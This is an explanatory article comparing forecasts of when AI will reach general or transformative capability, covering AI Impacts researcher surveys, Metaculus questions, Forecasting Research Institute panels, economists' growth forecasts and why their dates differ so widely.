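The last row comes from the round that AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that 1,580 researchers took part, about 10% of those invited. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey drew on. The answers also predate every model released in 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

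Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. These years are therefore not medians of the researchers' own dates. If 45% of respondents saw almost no chance before 2200, the average would reach 50% before then only once the other 55% were about 91% sure. A large and very sceptical minority can thus push the predicted year back by decades.

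### Why the two questions get different answers

AI Impacts asked each participant only one of the two questions, chosen at random, so the gap must come mostly from the questions, not the participants. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for several generations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they suggest several possibilities.

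Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The possibility of disruption could make the occupation date somewhat later, but researchers would have to think a disruption very likely for it to account for the 69-year gap between the two dates.

The occupation question also came after respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be replaced. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind.

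Another suggestion is that people picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The jobs they named as the last to be automated don't support this very well, since the largest group was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and then healthcare.

Finally, some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace people. In that case, the later date includes some of the delay that Kapoor and Narayanan expect, though nobody can tell how much.

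The predicted date also depends on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the year in which the chance of success would reach a stated level, and the other half gave the chance of success by a stated year. Although the definition of the event was the same, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

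People who report these surveys often leave out such details. Sarma and colleagues describe the task question as one about machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. That is close to the wording of Müller and Bostrom's older survey, and it sets a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that other writers have reported the task dates far more often than the occupation dates. It combines the two questions into a single estimate, which prevents people from choosing the date they prefer but hides how much the wording changed the dates.

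### Forecasts in late 2026

On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,800 people had predicted the arrival of "weakly general AI" by late July 2026, and their combined forecast was August 2028. To count, a single system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test like the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition
- score at least 90% on questions about whom or what a pronoun refers to, which require common sense
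- score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten past papers
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The best models have long been able to do school mathematics easily, but their training text probably includes far more than ten past exam papers. The Loebner Prize has not been held since 2019. August 2028 is therefore partly a forecast of when somebody will run these particular tests.

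About 1,900 people had predicted when the "first general AI system" would arrive, and their forecast was October 2032. This system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine, and answer exam questions and programming problems at a high level. It must also control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions. The robot requirement may explain much of the four-year difference between the two dates. Neither question requires AI to change anything outside a laboratory.

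The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction.

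The AI Futures Project expects a series of milestones in AI research. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. This milestone is stricter than an automated coder because the system must also be much faster and cheaper than the best human engineers. The scenario reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, but by November 2025 the team's median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. A scenario describes one way things could go, so its dates aren't necessarily the team's median forecasts.

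*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary office work. It draws on more than 60,000 judgments, by people experienced in the jobs concerned, of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks that language models could attempt. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. Work counted as a success if its quality was minimally sufficient, a standard many employers would find too low.

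| Target | Forecaster | Date given | Conditions | When made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | *AI 2027* scenario | March 2027 | One storyline, not a median | April 2025 |
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus users | August 2028 | One system passes four set tests | July 2026 |
| 88 to 97% success at most text-based tasks | Mertens and colleagues | 2030 | Recent trends continue | July 2026 |
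| Strong AGI | *AI 2027* team | 2030 to 2035 | Range of the members' medians | November 2025 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus users | October 2032 | Includes a robotics test | July 2026 |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Cotra | By about 2036 | More likely than not; needs robots and factories in place | January 2026 |
| Growth of 30% a year or more | McCluskey | By 2040 | General-purpose robots by around 2030 | 2026 |
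| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers | 2042 | Science continues undisrupted; feasibility only | December 2024 |
| AGI, on the panel's definition | Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2050 | Most of the panel agrees it exists before 2100 | April to May 2026 |
| US growth of 3.5% a year | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2050 | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | Published March 2026 |
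| Self-sufficient AI population | Lee | About 2076 | Median; may never happen | 2026 |
| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | AI researchers | 2098 | Feasibility only | December 2024 |

### Why the rows are hard to compare

The word "AGI" can refer to very different events. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. In total, 65% dated AGI to 2031 or earlier, about two decades before the date given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The Cybernews sample was small and included different people, so the definition can't explain the whole difference, but matching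 people at "a wide range" of tasks is easier than matching them in every non-physical occupation.

Some predicted dates also apply only if something else happens. If everyone on the Institute's panel shared its median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%, and it would not reach 50% until later. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI in 2050" would overstate the panel's confidence.

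Even the 80% is a prediction about the panel's future opinions. Such questions are easier to settle than questions about AGI itself, but their answers are easy to misread. In an earlier survey, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would judge in 2030 that rapid AI progress had occurred. The Institute first reported this figure as a probability, but changed its wording after a critic objected, according to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of the panel would see rapid progress would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everybody would.

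Cotra's and Lee's dates each reflect one person's account of how events will unfold, and one can ask either of them to defend the steps. A median of 1,800 people's forecasts has no single account behind it. If half of the forecasters expected very rapid progress and half expected almost none, the median could fall in a year that hardly anyone considers likely. But an individual forecast, such as Kurzweil's 2029 or Vinge's 2030, depends more on one person's mistakes than a median does.

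The biggest differences are between forecasts of what AI will be able to do and forecasts of how much people will use it. Mertens and colleagues think models will be able to do most text-based tasks acceptably by 2030. Portfolio reports that the Institute's experts expected generative AI to assist with only 18% of American working hours that year. Both forecasts may be right, since people may not use AI for every task it can do, and much paid work isn't text-based.

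Economists' forecasts differ again because they usually predict a number for a fixed year, not the year of an event. With no AI scenario assumed, economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 2.5%. That is above the usual official and private forecasts, which run from 1.7% in the long run to 2.0% in the medium run, but it isn't a transformation. In the fast scenario, experts expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with about half of the fall, or ten million jobs, due to AI. That would be a big social change, but growth would be only around 4%, so a forecaster who looked only at growth would miss much of it.

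Different units can also make growth forecasts look more or less alike than they are. Karger and colleagues cite one model in which AI makes American output 1.5% larger by 2035. They also cite an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries over ten years. Compounded over the decade, that would make output per hour about 4 to 14% higher, which is several times the first estimate even though "1.3 points" looks smaller than "1.5%". Jones and Tonetti's growth explosion shortly before 2060 doesn't belong in the table because it shows what would follow from an assumption and isn't a prediction.

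### Splitting one date into three parts

Suppose that two forecasters, Ines and Karl, want to predict when machines will do half of the work that people were paid for in 2026, including physical work. They agree about when AI will be able to do any remote job, but not about what follows:

| | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do any remote job | 2032 | 2032 |
| Delay before wide use | 3 years | 12 years |
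| Time to build enough robots, factories and power stations | 5 years | 16 years |
| Machines do half of the paid work of 2026 | 2040 | 2060 |

Ines and Karl both have reasonable views. Ines is closer to Cotra, who expects short delays in the most important industries. Karl is closer to Davidson, who allowed about 10 years for businesses to adopt AI, and to Lee, who allowed 10 to 20 years for mass production of robots.

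If a new benchmark result convinced both of them that the ability would arrive in 2030, their final dates would become 2038 and 2058, still 20 years apart. To narrow the gap, they would need evidence about the delays, such as how long companies take to redesign a job around AI or how soon a new robot factory reaches full production.

The example assumes that construction starts only after AI is in wide use. If adoption and construction both began in 2032, the longer delay would determine the date, giving 2037 for Ines and 2048 for Karl. The gap would shrink from 20 years to 11 with no change in either forecaster's estimates. Forecasters who split a date into stages should therefore say which stages can overlap.

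They also shouldn't simply add up their median estimates. Suppose the two delays are independent, and each has a 60% chance of lasting 2 years and a 40% chance of lasting 20. The median for each is 2 years, which suggests a total of 4. But the chance that both are short is only 36%, so the median total is 22 years. Long delays are always possible in construction and regulation, so adding medians tends to make the final date too early. In this example, the error disappears if the delays are always short or long together, because the chance that both are short is then 60% and the median total is 4 years. This could happen if they shared a cause, such as whether AI was good enough to plan factories and guide companies through the changes.

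### Whether the dispute is really about technology

The disagreement between Ines and Karl is the kind that Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, consider fundamental. They argue that disputes about whether AGI will transform society are mostly philosophical disputes about how technology changes over history, and much less about the machines themselves. They call the two sides transformationalists and skeptics, and think the sides differ over three questions:

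- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people would recognise it
- how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology
- whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them up, keep level with them or fall behind.

In their view, no scientific proof can answer any of the three.

Their historical examples show how much a date can depend on the choice of curve. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Skeptics have made similar mistakes. Theodore Modis criticised Kurzweil for mistaking S-curves, which level off, for exponential growth. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

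The forecasts by McCluskey and the economists in the table fit Fisher and Severini's claim very well. The economists' fast scenario and McCluskey's forecast both include very capable robots by about 2030. But McCluskey predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, and the median economist predicts 3.5% by 2050. Most of that difference must come from beliefs about how quickly economies can reorganise and build.

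The disagreement between Cotra and Lee fits it only partly. Lee's doubts about how fast factories could increase the number of robots concern industrial history. But they also argue about touch sensors, worn-out motors and whether better control software would make today's robots useful, all of which engineers can test.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, suggests that the company's staff and the American public differ more over what AI will be able to do than over how that would affect jobs. It found that 91% of staff but only 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff, compared with 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. People who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment,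 and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

This appears to contradict Karger and colleagues, who found that experts disagreed mainly about effects. But those experts had fairly similar expectations about ability, so ability could explain less of their disagreement. It explains more of the difference between Anthropic's staff and the general public because their expectations about ability are very different. Unemployment is also only one effect, and the average link can be similar in two groups even if people within each group disagree.

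The largest gaps between dates don't always come from disagreement. The researchers who gave 2042 and those who gave 2098 were randomly assigned groups from the same population, so different philosophies can't explain the 56-year gap. The two Metaculus dates also differ because the questions have different requirements, and one person could give both dates without contradiction.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers mostly agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and gradually become able to develop AI by itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. On Fisher and Severini's account, this is a dispute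 about whether innovation outpaces its bottlenecks. But the answer also depends on how quickly research gets harder and how much a shortage of chips slows it, both of which companies could measure.

Fisher and Severini's third question is broad enough to cover almost any disagreement about the pace of AI, which makes their claim hard to refute. They also exaggerate when they say that expecting AGI soon requires believing in exponential progress and a historical process that stays much the same over the long term. Someone who accepts October 2032 as the date for Metaculus's general AI system has to assume that current trends will last about six more years, but can be agnostic about the rest of history. Their claim is more convincing for forecasts that reach several decades beyond the arrival of a new ability, because trends in AI are little help in predicting how societies will respond.
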